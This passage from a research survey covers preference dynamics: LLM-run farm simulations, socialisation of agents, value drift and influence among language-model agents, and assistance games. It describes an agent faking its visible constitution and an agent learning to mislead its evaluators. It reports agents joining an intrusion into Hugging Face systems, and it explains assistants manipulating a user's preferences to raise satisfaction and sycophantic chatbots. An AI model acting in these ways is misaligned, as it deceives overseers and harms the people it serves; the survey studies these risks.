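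Chassang's remedy is to make enforcement depend on how many others enforce. Pragmatic enforcers share and refuse trade only when they are a large enough majority. In a minority, they behave like selfish farms and keep their numbers up. If they start sharing only above a high enough threshold (two-thirds when they eventually give away half), they never invest less than selfish farms do. With such a threshold and rare mutations, a population of just these two types consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time in the long run. This guarantee is modest, since two types that always did equally well would each make up the whole population half the time. The remedy also has a drawback for humans, who get nothing from pragmatic enforcers in bad times.

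### Farms run by language models

Chassang then had language models run the farms. Each of the 100 farms had a constitution, a numbered list of principles in plain English, which was its only memory. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna read the constitution and chose what to plant, whether to trade and how much beer to return to humans. Every round, 40 farms died, and the farms that won the vacant places passed on their constitutions.

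Constitutions also changed within a farm's lifetime. For each farm, the model had a 25% chance per round of rewriting one of the ten principle slots from scratch, using only the last round's results. Every farm then revised its whole list, with instructions to keep what it knew and add new observations, especially about which seeds yielded most.

All 100 farms started with the same constitution. The altruist constitution required a farm to return at least half its beer to humans and avoid rotten seeds. The first-order version added a rule against trading with anyone not committed to returning at least 40%. The recursive version also required partners to be selective themselves, "including a rule like this one".

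The pragmatic version was milder than the theory. A farm returned half its beer if its partner was committed to sharing, and 30% otherwise. It also learned what share of all beer had gone to humans in the previous round. Above 40%, it applied all its trading rules, and below 40% it required only that its partner return something. Each constitution went through ten runs of 100 rounds:

| Starting constitution | Beer produced | Beer to humans | Share to humans | Successful trades |
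|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 13.9% | 99% |
| First-order enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 21.6% | 92% |
| Recursive enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 26.7% | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33.0% | 77% |

Sharing collapsed quickly among altruists and more slowly among enforcers. By the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions returned only about 6% of their beer. Few farms became purely selfish, but their commitments to humans weakened, became conditional, or gave way to notes on growth and seeds. Farms kept refusing productive trades even after most of the sharing that those refusals were meant to protect had disappeared.

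Recursive enforcers returned a larger share of their beer than first-order enforcers did, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). They also refused so many trades that humans received almost the same amount of beer from both. Pragmatic enforcers refused about as many trades as recursive enforcers but gave humans 25% more beer. The share they returned stayed above the others' throughout, although it declined too.

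The mathematical account of collapse explains less of this than it seems to. With 50 farms instead of ten, a lone selfish farm among recursive enforcers would take over only about once in 400 million attempts, so collapse within 100 rounds must have come mainly from frequent rewriting, which is much more likely to weaken a commitment than to restore it. Each principle had a 2.5% chance of being replaced each round, so even without competition between farms, it had only an 8% chance of lasting 100 rounds. Runs in which farms rewrote their constitutions but multiplied at random would show how much selection added.

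Repetition may account for some of the pragmatic constitution's success. Returning beer to humans appears in one principle of the altruist constitution, two principles of each of the two stricter enforcers' constitutions, and three of the pragmatic one. More mentions give a commitment more chances to survive rewriting. A constitution that repeated the commitment three times but had no trading rules would be a useful comparison.

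Chassang repeated the experiment with two other models. With Qwen3-8B, an open model, the shares returned to humans were 17%, 25%, 27% and 34%, in the same order as before. With gpt-5-mini, Chassang tried two ways of choosing which principle to rewrite and ran each constitution only once under each. The pragmatic constitution came first both times. But when only slots already in use could be rewritten, first-order enforcers gave humans more than recursive enforcers did, 4,255 units against 3,792. Pragmatic enforcement therefore did best with every model, but recursive enforcement did not always beat first-order enforcement, even though that is the theory's clearest prediction.

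### When humans do the selecting

In the farming game, humans don't influence which agents multiply. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study the opposite case, where people reward some actions and only agents that take them are copied. These agents don't interact with each other. Each must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, for example sending a confidential document or withholding it.

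All copies of an agent face the same situation at the same time. Suppose people reward completing the task in 80% of generations and observing the rule in the other 20%. A population that always completes the task dies out the first time people reward the rule. The population grows fastest when 80% of its copies complete the task and 20% observe the rule. If each successful copy leaves two descendants, this population grows by about 21% a generation in the long run, compared with 5% for one in which 95% of copies complete the task. Each copy in the 80–20 population succeeds only 68% of the time, less often than a copy that always completes the task, but some copies succeed in every generation.

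The exact match depends on the copies sharing the same risk. If each copy faced a separate situation, always completing the task would be best. If copies shared a situation only half the time, the best share would be 88%.

An agent designed with fixed weights on the task and the rule has the same weakness as the linear altruist. Whatever weight it gives the rule, it will break the rule if the task is valuable enough, even where people never reward doing so. Brennan and colleagues instead favour an agent that counts how often people have rewarded each action in each kind of situation and chooses actions in the same proportions. They call this socialisation when the rewards reflect human judgement.

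Socialisation wears off if the agent later trains in a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only completing the task. After 100 human lessons against breaking a rule, it takes 100 sandbox lessons before most copies break it. If an evaluator checks one random copy at each lesson, however, a violation is more likely than not to appear within 12 lessons. After 1,000 human lessons, it takes 1,000 sandbox lessons before most copies break the rule, but a violation is more likely than not to appear within 37. More socialisation therefore delays the first detected violation much less than it delays the point at which most copies break the rule.

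An agent that forgets has far less protection. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new lesson, seven sandbox lessons are enough to reverse any amount of socialisation. If it moves a fifth of the way, as the dynamic agent in the prisoner's dilemma did when it revised its concern, four are enough.

Brennan and colleagues found the same contrast in small neural networks. Networks that learned to predict which action people would reward and kept training on their whole history broke the rules in 12% of cases after about 21 sandbox lessons per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest lesson broke them in over 97% of cases after three or four. These networks are much simpler than language models, and Brennan and colleagues only propose the corresponding experiment on a language model.

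A built-in prohibition is permanent, but it can be wrong. If people reward the forbidden action 5% of the time, a population that never takes it lasts only 20 encounters on average. A strong initial bias against the action is a compromise. An agent that starts as if it had already seen 10,000 lessons against the action commits an expected 0.014 violations in 139 encounters, compared with 4.5 for an agent that starts undecided. But the biased agent is also slow to discover that the designer was mistaken.

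### From the models to actual AI agents

The enforcers in the farming game can read each other's constitutions, which do guide behaviour. A farm that displayed the recursive enforcers' rules but secretly kept all its beer would trade with everyone and expand twice as fast as the recursive enforcers. By Heller and Mohlin's reasoning, sharing would survive only if faking a constitution hurt a farm more than the saved beer helped it.

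Chassang treats visibility as a design choice for AI agents, but concedes that it is hard to achieve. Anthropic publishes details of the constitution it writes for its Claude models, but outsiders cannot easily check that it guides each important decision, and checking might expose trade secrets. Agents could instead judge each other by observed choices. It is also not entirely clear what the agents in the experiment saw. According to the main text, gpt-6-luna read its partner's full constitution, but an appendix describes a summary that picked out exactly the commitments and trading rules that mattered. Enforcement would be harder for agents that had to find those rules themselves.

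Whether agents with more resources make more copies of themselves is also uncertain. Chassang looks for a real example of this in an incident in the summer of 2026, when about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test joined an intrusion into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents passed techniques and goals to each other through a shared message board, but nothing in the official reports suggests that they created full copies. Brennan and colleagues add that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired their behaviour.

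Today, developers and customers largely decide which agents to copy, so the model of socialisation is closer to current practice in that respect. But the model also assumes that evaluators correctly observe which action deserves a reward. An agent that learned to mislead its evaluators would be copied even though it didn't follow their judgement.

Chassang's remedy depends on agents needing one another. A company whose agents grew both barley and hops and brewed their own beer would have no trade to lose, so other farms could not make it share.

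## Preferences that spread through social influence

A preference can spread through contact alone. Children pick up their parents' attitudes, a person who talks to an AI assistant every day may come to share its tastes, and an agent that reads other agents' answers may change its own. Selection spreads a preference because the agents that hold it earn more or because someone rewards what they do, but contact can spread a preference whether or not it benefits the agents that adopt it. Generosity can therefore spread to agents who lose by it, and selfishness to a group that was doing well without it.

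### Averaging with neighbours

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple rule for how opinions in a group change. Each agent divides its trust between itself and the others in fixed shares that add up to 1. In every round it replaces its opinion with the average of everyone's opinions, weighted by that trust:

new opinion of i = sum over all j of (i's trust in j × opinion of j)

DeGroot had beliefs in mind, but the rule works equally well for concern weights. Suppose three agents stand in a row. The middle agent gives half its trust to itself and a quarter to each neighbour. The agents at the ends give half to themselves and half to the middle one. Their starting weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and each cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma when its weight is above 1/3. The outcome depends on where the most generous agent stands:

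| Round | Most generous agent in the middle | Most generous agent at one end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30, 0.60, 0.00 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.38, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.41, 0.38, 0.34 | 0.38, 0.30, 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.39, 0.38, 0.36 | 0.34, 0.30, 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.38, 0.38, 0.37 | 0.32, 0.30, 0.28 |
| In the long run | 0.375 each | 0.30 each |

All three agents in the first group cooperate from round 2 on, while no one in the second group cooperates from round 4 on. The middle agent's starting weight counts for half of the final value and each end agent's counts for a quarter, because both end agents are influenced by the middle one.

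A group like this always reaches agreement if every agent influences every other, directly or through others, and each keeps some trust in itself. A single agent that ignores all the others can decide the outcome. If the selfish agent in the first group ignored its neighbour and stayed at 0, it would slowly pull the other two down to 0, and neither would cooperate after round 4.

Social influence can also spread preferences between generations. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, describe models in which a child's trait is a weighted average of its parent's trait and the average trait of other role models. If the weights are fixed and all family lines influence one another, the population ends up in a "melting-pot" equilibrium where everyone has the same trait.

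### What parents pass on

Real populations often stay mixed for a long time. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, explain this with a model in which traits don't blend. Each person has trait a or trait b. A parent with trait a passes it on directly with probability τa. If that fails, the child copies a randomly chosen adult, who has trait a with probability q, the share of a in the population. Parents with trait b succeed with probability τb. The share of a then changes by

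q(1 − q)(τa − τb)

per generation. Suppose 20% of parents are altruists who succeed 60% of the time, while selfish parents succeed 20% of the time. In the next generation 26.4% are altruists, however much altruism costs them in material payoff. If the two probabilities never change, the trait with the higher one takes over completely.

Bisin and Verdier's own contribution is to let parents choose how hard they try. They assume what they call imperfect empathy: parents care about their children but judge the children's actions by their own preferences. A selfish parent thinks a generous child is making a mistake, and an altruistic parent thinks the same of a selfish child. Write ΔVa for how much better a parent with trait a thinks it is for the child to have trait a. Extra effort matters only when the child would otherwise have copied someone with trait b, which happens with probability 1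 − q. If effort costs τ²/2, the best choice is

τa = (1 − q) × ΔVa

and, by the same reasoning, τb = q × ΔVb. The population stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

q = ΔVa / (ΔVa + ΔVb)

In the prisoner's dilemma, an altruistic parent with λ = 0.5 judges that a child gains 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 by cooperating rather than defecting, whatever the child's partner does. A selfish parent judges that a child gains 1 by defecting rather than cooperating. The altruists' share of the population therefore settles at 0.5/1.5, or one third. With random matching, altruists then earn 1 on average and selfish agents earn 2. Selection by payoff would eliminate the altruists, but they survive here because each altruistic parent faces a mostly selfish society and tries harder to counter its influence.

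Diversity lasts when minorities put more effort into passing on their trait than majorities do. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution, because family influence makes up for what is missing from the wider society. Formally, parents' effort must fall as their trait becomes more common and reach zero when everybody has it. The population then moves to the same mixture from any starting point where both traits are present. They report that the result also holds when the two groups have different numbers of children. If parents instead try harder the more common their trait is, perhaps because schools and neighbours help them, the population tends towards uniformity.

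With more than two traits, a moderate trait can disappear while the extremes survive. Wu and Zhang's 2022 model, which Bisin and Verdier discuss in their survey, has two extreme ideologies and one moderate one. If parents object to an adjacent ideology with strength 1, extremists object to the opposite extreme with strength 3, and all three ideologies are equally common, then extremists face an average objection of 4/3 and moderates 2/3. Moderates therefore put half as much effort into passing on their ideology, and they eventually disappear. This happens whenever extremists object to the opposite extreme at least twice as strongly as to the middle; otherwise all three ideologies survive. If people averaged their preferences instead, everyone would become moderate, so how preferences pass between people matters as much as who meets whom.

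### How institutions change what spreads

Both models take as given who listens to whom. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets and other institutions largely determine this, and that they shape what people want as well as what they can get. An institution influences who deals with whom, whether they meet again, and whose behaviour newcomers see and copy. A firm that moved the generous agent from the middle of the row to one end would change the group's preferences without changing anyone's pay. In an anonymous market, traders seldom meet twice and know little about each other, so they have few chances to notice generosity, let alone learn it.

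Incentives can have lasting effects too. In a study Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, some day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. As with the Boston firemen, the lasting change in behaviour suggests that something other than the incentive had changed. But the parents may have concluded from the small fine that lateness was not much of a nuisance. That would be a change in their beliefs, and they could have cared about the teachers as much as before.

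### Rankings instead of numbers

Averaging requires preferences to be numbers on a common scale. Many preferences are only rankings, often incomplete because people have never compared some of the options. *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues, 2023) represents a preference as a list of comparisons of the form "A is at least as good as B". To be consistent, a list that includes "A is at least as good as B" and "B is at least as good as C" must also include "A is at least as good as C". An agent is undecided between A and B if its list includes neither "A is at least as good as B" nor the reverse, and indifferent if it includes both.

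Two basic ways to combine such lists are the meet, which keeps only the comparisons that both agents make, and the join, which keeps every comparison either agent makes plus whatever follows from them together. Suppose one agent would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it, and another would rather exploit it. The meet leaves them undecided between the two actions, and the join makes them indifferent. If their preferences were instead represented by concern weights on opposite sides of 1/3, the average weight would usually still favour one action. The join can also produce preferences that neither agent held. If one agent ranks A over B and the other ranks B over C, the join ranks A over C.

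In a larger network, an agent can adopt a comparison when at least r of its neighbours make it, along with any comparisons that follow from it. A stubborn agent has a high r. Riess and colleagues prove that a wide class of such rules has at least one stable arrangement, and often several, in which no agent revises its preferences. If agents only ever add comparisons, they reach a stable arrangement in a finite number of rounds.

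Their simulation had 20 agents who ranked five options, reported their preferences honestly, and added comparisons but never dropped any. In the network they show in detail, each agent had four neighbours. Every agent reached a stable ranking, but disagreement between neighbours never fell, and neighbours who disagreed at the start ended up disagreeing more. This is weaker evidence of polarisation than it seems because of how Riess and colleagues measure disagreement. They count a disagreement whenever one agent ranks A at least as high as B and its neighbour ranks B at least as high as A. That count cannot fall when agents never drop a comparison. It also includes pairs in which both agents are indifferent between A and B, and so agree.

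### What agreement does for cooperation

Shared preferences remove some conflicts. In the choice between the fight and the opera, the man and the woman disagree only because their tastes differ. If he comes to like the opera as much as she does, both get a payoff of 2 there and neither has a reason to go anywhere else.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agreement helps only if the agents converge on enough concern for each other. The three agents who converge on 0.30 all defect because they are below the threshold of 1/3. Although their preferences are identical, each most prefers the outcome where it alone defects. Social influence leaves such a group entirely above or entirely below the threshold, whereas a population in which parents shape preferences can keep a third of its members cooperating indefinitely.

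Shared tastes can also create rivalry. Suppose two farmers divide two plots of land. One values the river plot at 3 and the hill plot at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each takes their favourite, and the total value is 6. If the second farmer adopts the first one's tastes, both want the river plot, so the total is at most 4, and each would spend up to 2 to get the better plot. If both spent that much fighting, the total would fall to 0. If they instead met halfway and each valued both plots at 2, they would have nothing to fight over, but the total would still be 4 rather than 6.

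Farmers who care about each other have less reason to fight over the river plot. If the winner gains 2, the other loses 2, and each weights the other's payoff by λ = 0.5, winning is worth only 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Social influence therefore promotes cooperation when it spreads concern for others, but increases rivalry when it spreads a taste for the same scarce thing.

### Influence between language-model agents

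Language-model agents often read each other's output before they answer, which makes them open to this kind of influence. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured this influence for 56 values from a standard psychological survey, including equality, wealth and obedience. For each value they wrote ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities. A language model scored the answers from 0 (complete rejection of the value) to 10 (complete endorsement).

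To measure a single agent's susceptibility, Liu and colleagues showed it answers from five other agents and then asked for an updated answer. They instructed some of the five to embrace or reject the value strongly, and varied how hard the group pushed. They then fitted a straight line:

agent's score = β × average score of the others + c

The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. If it is 0.5, the agent's answer moves half a point for every point the others move on average. Across the 56 values, mean susceptibility was 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B. An agent followed the others more closely when their answers were worded more differently, even though their average score was about the same.

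For Qwen3-8B, the slope ranged from about 1 for detachment and preserving one's public image to well below 0.3 for a few values. Values about other people's welfare were among the hardest to shift, with mean slopes of 0.47 for benevolence and 0.42 for universalism. Liu and colleagues suggest that prosocial values are harder to shift because societies share them so widely. But pleasure and enjoying life, which are hardly prosocial, also averaged 0.42, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

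The constant c makes this rule behave differently from DeGroot's. If c is 4 and β is 0.5, a group left to itself settles at 8, because 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8. If an outsider pushed every agent in one round to 0, the agents in the following rounds would answer 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, moving back towards the model's default of 8. A group of DeGroot agents pushed to 0 would stay there. When the slope β is below 1, the effect of a single push fades, so a lasting change requires continued pressure.

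Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with layers of five agents. They disturbed the whole first layer and let each later layer read the one before it. The disturbance persisted for a value with a slope of 0.98 but soon faded for one with a slope of 0.28. If each layer passed on a fraction of the disturbance exactly equal to the slope β, about 94% would remain after three steps in the first case and 2% in the second.

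Liu and colleagues' second measure, system susceptibility, covers the whole network: the average change in the final agents' scores, divided by the size of the disturbance at its source. They disturbed one agent at a time in chains, trees, stars and other networks of 4 to 11 agents, all running Qwen3-8B. When they divided by how far the disturbed agent actually moved, average susceptibility was between 0.11 and 0.21, depending on the network. A disturbance spread further if the disturbed agent could reach more of the final agents, and less far if that agent also heard from many undisturbed ones.

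Some effects were much larger than these averages. In a separate set of 60 combinations of value, network and position, the mean was 0.10, but the final agent that moved most shifted by 0.20 on average and by more than 0.40 in four cases. An agent's susceptibility is also not enough to predict how a network will behave. Even a formula that combined β with simple facts about the network's shape explained only 12% of the variation.

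Liu and colleagues also tested a writing team of three Qwen3-8B agents, in which a planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it and a reviser polished it. In half of the 36 runs, they told only the planner to hold a particular value, either detachment or national security. On a scale from 1 to 7, the final text then scored 6.89 for detachment and 7 for national security, compared with 3 and 4 in the ordinary runs. The planner's value carried through to the final text almost undiminished. However, the drafter's job was to write up the outline, and the reviser was told not to add new claims, so both may have done their jobs without adopting the planner's values.

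### A society that starts out wrong

*ValueFlow* measures how much an agent changes under pressure from others. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, ask whether agents with different values keep them through ordinary conversation. They gave 1,238 agents the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each agent had a position on two scales, traditional to secular and survival (security first) to self-expression. It also had a randomly assigned style of argument.

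The agents discussed topics such as unemployment benefits and water limits for farmers in pairs. There were 3,895 conversations, with about ten turns each, and the average agent took part in about six. After each one, the agent stored a summary of what had happened and how it might affect its values, and carried this into the next. The researchers ran the simulation with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, and had another language model, Gemini-3-Flash, judge which values the agents expressed. An agent counted as faithful if it clearly leaned towards its assigned values in its first two conversations, and as drifting if its position over the whole history differed from its position in those two:

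| Model | Faithful at the start | Drifted later | Faithful without background details | Drifted without background details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 71% | 3.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 39% | 8.5% |

More than half of the agents failed from the start to express their assigned values, while few changed afterwards. A persuasive style multiplied the odds of failure by three to five. The last two columns come from a smaller test with 82 agents that received only their values, without age, religion, occupation or other details. In this test, GPT-4o and Gemini were much better at expressing their values at the start. The details, meant to make the agents more realistic, apparently interfered with the assigned values.

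The simulated population also differed from the survey sample. The share of agents that were both traditional and survival-oriented rose from 10% as assigned to 18% with GPT-4o, 37% with Gemini and 39% with Gemma. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 20% to between 7% and 13%. Atif and colleagues attribute this distortion to repeated interaction, but that explanation seems inconsistent with their drift figures. If only 6.4% of Gemma's agents drifted, most of the rise of 29 percentage points must already have been present in the first two conversations.

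The finding of little drift also needs some qualification. By the end of its second conversation, an agent had already exchanged about 20 turns with others, so rapid early influence would look like a failure to start with the right values. The later measurement covers the whole history, including those two conversations, which makes change harder to detect. The judge was also not very reliable, scoring 0.41 for agreement with human annotators on 40 conversations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as rough estimates. The gap between early failure and later drift is probably too large for these problems to explain, but judging errors could easily account for a drift rate of 2%.

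The large immediate shifts in *ValueFlow* are compatible with Atif and colleagues finding little drift. In *ValueFlow*, Liu and colleagues had several agents push another agent in the same direction, then immediately asked it for an updated answer. Atif and colleagues paired agents from different cultural backgrounds, so successive partners could push in different directions, and looked for changes that lasted over several conversations. An agent may shift toward a group's views while interacting with it and return to its default afterwards.

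### Saying and wanting

An agent that changes its answer may have changed what it wants, or it may only be saying what others want to hear. The model by Riess and colleagues allows for both, because the ranking an agent sends its neighbours can differ from the one it holds. An agent might reverse its true ranking, or send each neighbour that neighbour's own ranking. Their simulation covers only honest agents, but dishonest reports could also change what agents truly prefer. Suppose three agents each have a concern weight of 0.5 but report 0.2, because each assumes the others are selfish. If each agent averages its true weight with the weight it hears, and keeps reporting 0.2, the true weights fall to 0.35 after one round and 0.275 after two. All three then defect, because they now have the preference they had only pretended to have.

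Liu and colleagues state that they measure expressed values, but one of their checks rules out a simple form of conformity. When the other agents spoke confidently but took no position on the value, the agent's score varied by 1.94 points, compared with 6.12 when they argued for or against it. The agent was therefore responding mainly to what the others said rather than to how confident they sounded. It could still have been repeating their position to fit in. Liu and colleagues prompted it to examine the others' answers and then give an updated one, which may itself have encouraged agreement.

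The conversations did not retrain the model in either study. Anything an agent picked up from the others existed only in the text it was reading or in its memory. To find out whether a preference has changed, an experimenter would have to remove the others' answers, leave the agent its own memory, and see what it chooses when nobody it has talked to can observe it.

The choice should also require the agent to give up some of its own payoff. Suppose cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by b, whatever the partner does. A linear altruist cooperates when b is above 1/λ, so raising b until the agent starts to cooperate reveals its concern weight λ. An agent with λ = 0.2 switches at 5 and one with λ = 0.5 at 2. The experimenter would find this switching point in private, let the agent talk with generous agents, and then find it again in private with a stranger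 as partner. If the switching point falls from 5 to 2, the agent's concern for others has grown. If the agent talks generously in the group but still switches at 5 in private, it was only conforming.

Because the cost and the benefit don't depend on the partner's move, a change in what the agent expects of its partner cannot produce the shift. A second group of agents should read the same conversations with instructions only to correct the spelling. If they shift just as much, reading the words is enough to produce the shift, and social influence contributes little. Neither study included such a test. Even with this test, a language model may treat the points in a game as part of a role it is playing, in which case the switching point shows how it plays the role.

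## AI assistants and people whose preferences change

An AI assistant that works purely for one person is an extreme altruist, because only the person's payoff counts in its decisions. But it doesn't know at the start what the person wants, and by the time it finds out, the person may want something else, possibly because of the assistant's own behaviour.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model the assistant's task as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ that describes the human's tastes. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the human act. θ itself never changes. Researchers also call this an assistance game. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what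 someone wants from what they do.)

The robot learns what the human wants without coming to want the same things for itself. If a person heads for the coffee machine every morning, for example, the robot should learn to bring them coffee.

In one of the paper's examples, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If the robot sees two staples, its average estimate of θ falls from 1/2 to 1/6. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, because they are worth 50 and 90 of either kind would be worth 45.

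The robot has the same aim with both people and treats them differently only because its estimate changes. In the same way, Paul would soften towards Marsha if he learned that the owners had forced her to act as she did. An assistant of this kind has static preferences, even if its behaviour is flexible.

Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot. Suppose θ is 0.49. Making two staples would earn the human 1.02 right away, while making one of each would earn only 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make the mixed batch, worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that watched demonstrations to learn which places on a map were valuable learned more from those designed to teach than from those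 that simply collected the most reward. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a way to solve much larger games of this kind and to relax the assumption that the human acts rationally.

Assuming that θ is constant causes errors when people's preferences change. Suppose the human's θ moves from 1/6 to 5/6, and so the human makes two staples one day and two paperclips the next. A robot that has ruled out every value above 1/3 can't explain the paperclips. A robot that allows for mistakes treats the two days as conflicting evidence about a single θ, returns to an estimate of 1/2 and makes the mixed batch. That batch is worth 50 to the human on either day, while 90 of the item the human preferred that day would have been worth 75.

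### A person the assistant can change

Carroll and colleagues let θ change. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions over time, which has a set of world states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process instead has one reward function for each value of θ. Here θ includes anything that affects the person's judgment, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The rule now covers the state and θ together, so an action can change both the world and how the person judges it.

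One of the paper's examples is Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose the assistant can encourage her to eat a healthy meal, leave her alone, or soothe her worries and order fast food. How much she likes each of these depends on whether she is worried about her health:

| | Encourage | Leave alone | Reassure |
|---|---|---|---|
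| Worried Alice | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Reassured Alice | 1 | 4 | 7 |

She starts out worried. If the assistant encourages her, she is worried in the next period. If it reassures her, she is reassured in the next period, and if it leaves her alone, her state doesn't change. The assistant acts for two periods, and its score is how much she likes each action when the assistant takes it.

Encouraging Alice twice scores 3 + 3 = 6, and reassuring her twice scores 0 + 7 = 7. The assistant therefore scores higher by making Alice easier to please than by doing what she asked, although she would have given that plan 0 when she made the request. Alice really is more satisfied in the second period, so the assistant isn't cheating.

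The result depends on measuring both Alices' satisfaction on the same scale. If we halved reassured Alice's numbers, reassuring her twice would score only 3.5. Alice's behavior can't show how much satisfaction for one self equals a unit for the other. But an assistant that learns from clicks or ratings adds them up across both selves, and so compares the two without anyone having chosen the scale.

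In the prisoner's dilemma, the same incentive could lead an assistant to make a person willing to be exploited. A selfish person facing someone who always defects does best by defecting, which gives her a utility of 1. If an assistant raised her concern weight to 1, she would cooperate, and her material payoff would fall to 0 while her utility rose to 4. An assistant that counts only her satisfaction would prefer this outcome.

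Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent switch from one to the other. An assistant that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if the person's long-run average satisfaction is higher after it than it could ever be without it. Planning less far ahead sometimes helps. An assistant that looked only one period ahead would encourage Alice, because 3 is more than 0. But clickbait pleases users now and makes them distrust later recommendations, so only a system that looks further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

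### Which Alice should judge?

The two Alices disagree about which plan is best, and no plan is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous. They formalise eight standards for judging an assistant, and the Alice example shows what each one rewards:

| Standard | Whose preferences judge the plan | Best plan for Alice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | hers in each period, at the time | reassure twice (7) | rewards making people easier to please |
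| Final | hers at the end | reassure twice (14) | ignores every earlier self |
| Initial | hers at the start | encourage twice (6) | can lock old preferences in |
| Natural shifts | an average of those she might have had without the assistant | encourage twice (6) | gives up on improving them further |
| Constrained real-time | hers at the time, but the assistant must not alter how they develop | encourage twice (6) | may forbid almost everything |
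| Myopic | hers at the time, ignoring later periods | encourage twice (3 each time) | allows clickbait; limits ability |
| Privileged | one set that someone has declared correct | depends on the set | someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every set she could come to have | leave her alone | often allows nothing |

The four standards that have the assistant encourage Alice twice do so only because she was worried at the start. If she had started out reassured, all four would have it order fast food both times. Under the initial standard, the assistant would even talk her out of any health worries she later developed on her own. Retraining it on Alice's latest wishes may not help, because if it has kept her reassured, she will ask for more of the same.

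Judging by a person's initial preferences doesn't stop the assistant from changing them either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. With enough encouragement he would become one, and then hate it. By his initial preferences, the best plan is to make him a poet and keep him one, although he would be miserable in every later period.

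Carroll and colleagues argue that existing training methods already apply some of these standards without anyone having chosen them. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to the real-time standard. Language models often learn from people's preferences between finished answers, which resembles the final standard because an answer can influence readers before they judge it. Training can therefore reward a model for flattering readers or hiding information from them, which may help explain why chatbots are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

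ParetoUD is more cautious. A plan passes only if no reachable version of the person would rather have had no assistant, and if no other passing plan is better for one version without being worse for another. Encouraging Alice twice gives reassured Alice 2, when leaving her alone would have given her 8. Reassuring her twice gives worried Alice 0 instead of 4. No mixture passes either, so the assistant has to leave her alone. If the assistant could cook a meal worth 2.5 to worried Alice and 5 to reassured Alice, it could serve that, because both versions of her would prefer it to being left alone.

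The numbers in the table don't determine which version of Alice is right. Suppose her worries came from an obsession with dieting that was making her ill. Reassurance would then look like good care, even though the numbers could stay the same. Rewriting her changing preferences as constant ones would not settle the question either.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious assistants or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They show through examples that each standard can fail, but they don't estimate how often it would. They also assume that the assistant knows every version of the person and how its actions would change the person from one version to another. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self should count.

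### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think that caution of this kind leads nowhere, because every assistant that people use will influence them. They describe preferences as layered (immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values), as changing, and as partly formed by the interaction itself. They therefore want designers to govern how a person's preferences develop instead of trying to satisfy them at some chosen moment. In their model, the assistant estimates the person's well-being over the whole course of events and tries to improve that well-being, within five constraints:

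- Inner coherence limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would regret the course of events, judging by their preferences at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences may move from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.
- Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind the person's preferences do not grow on average.
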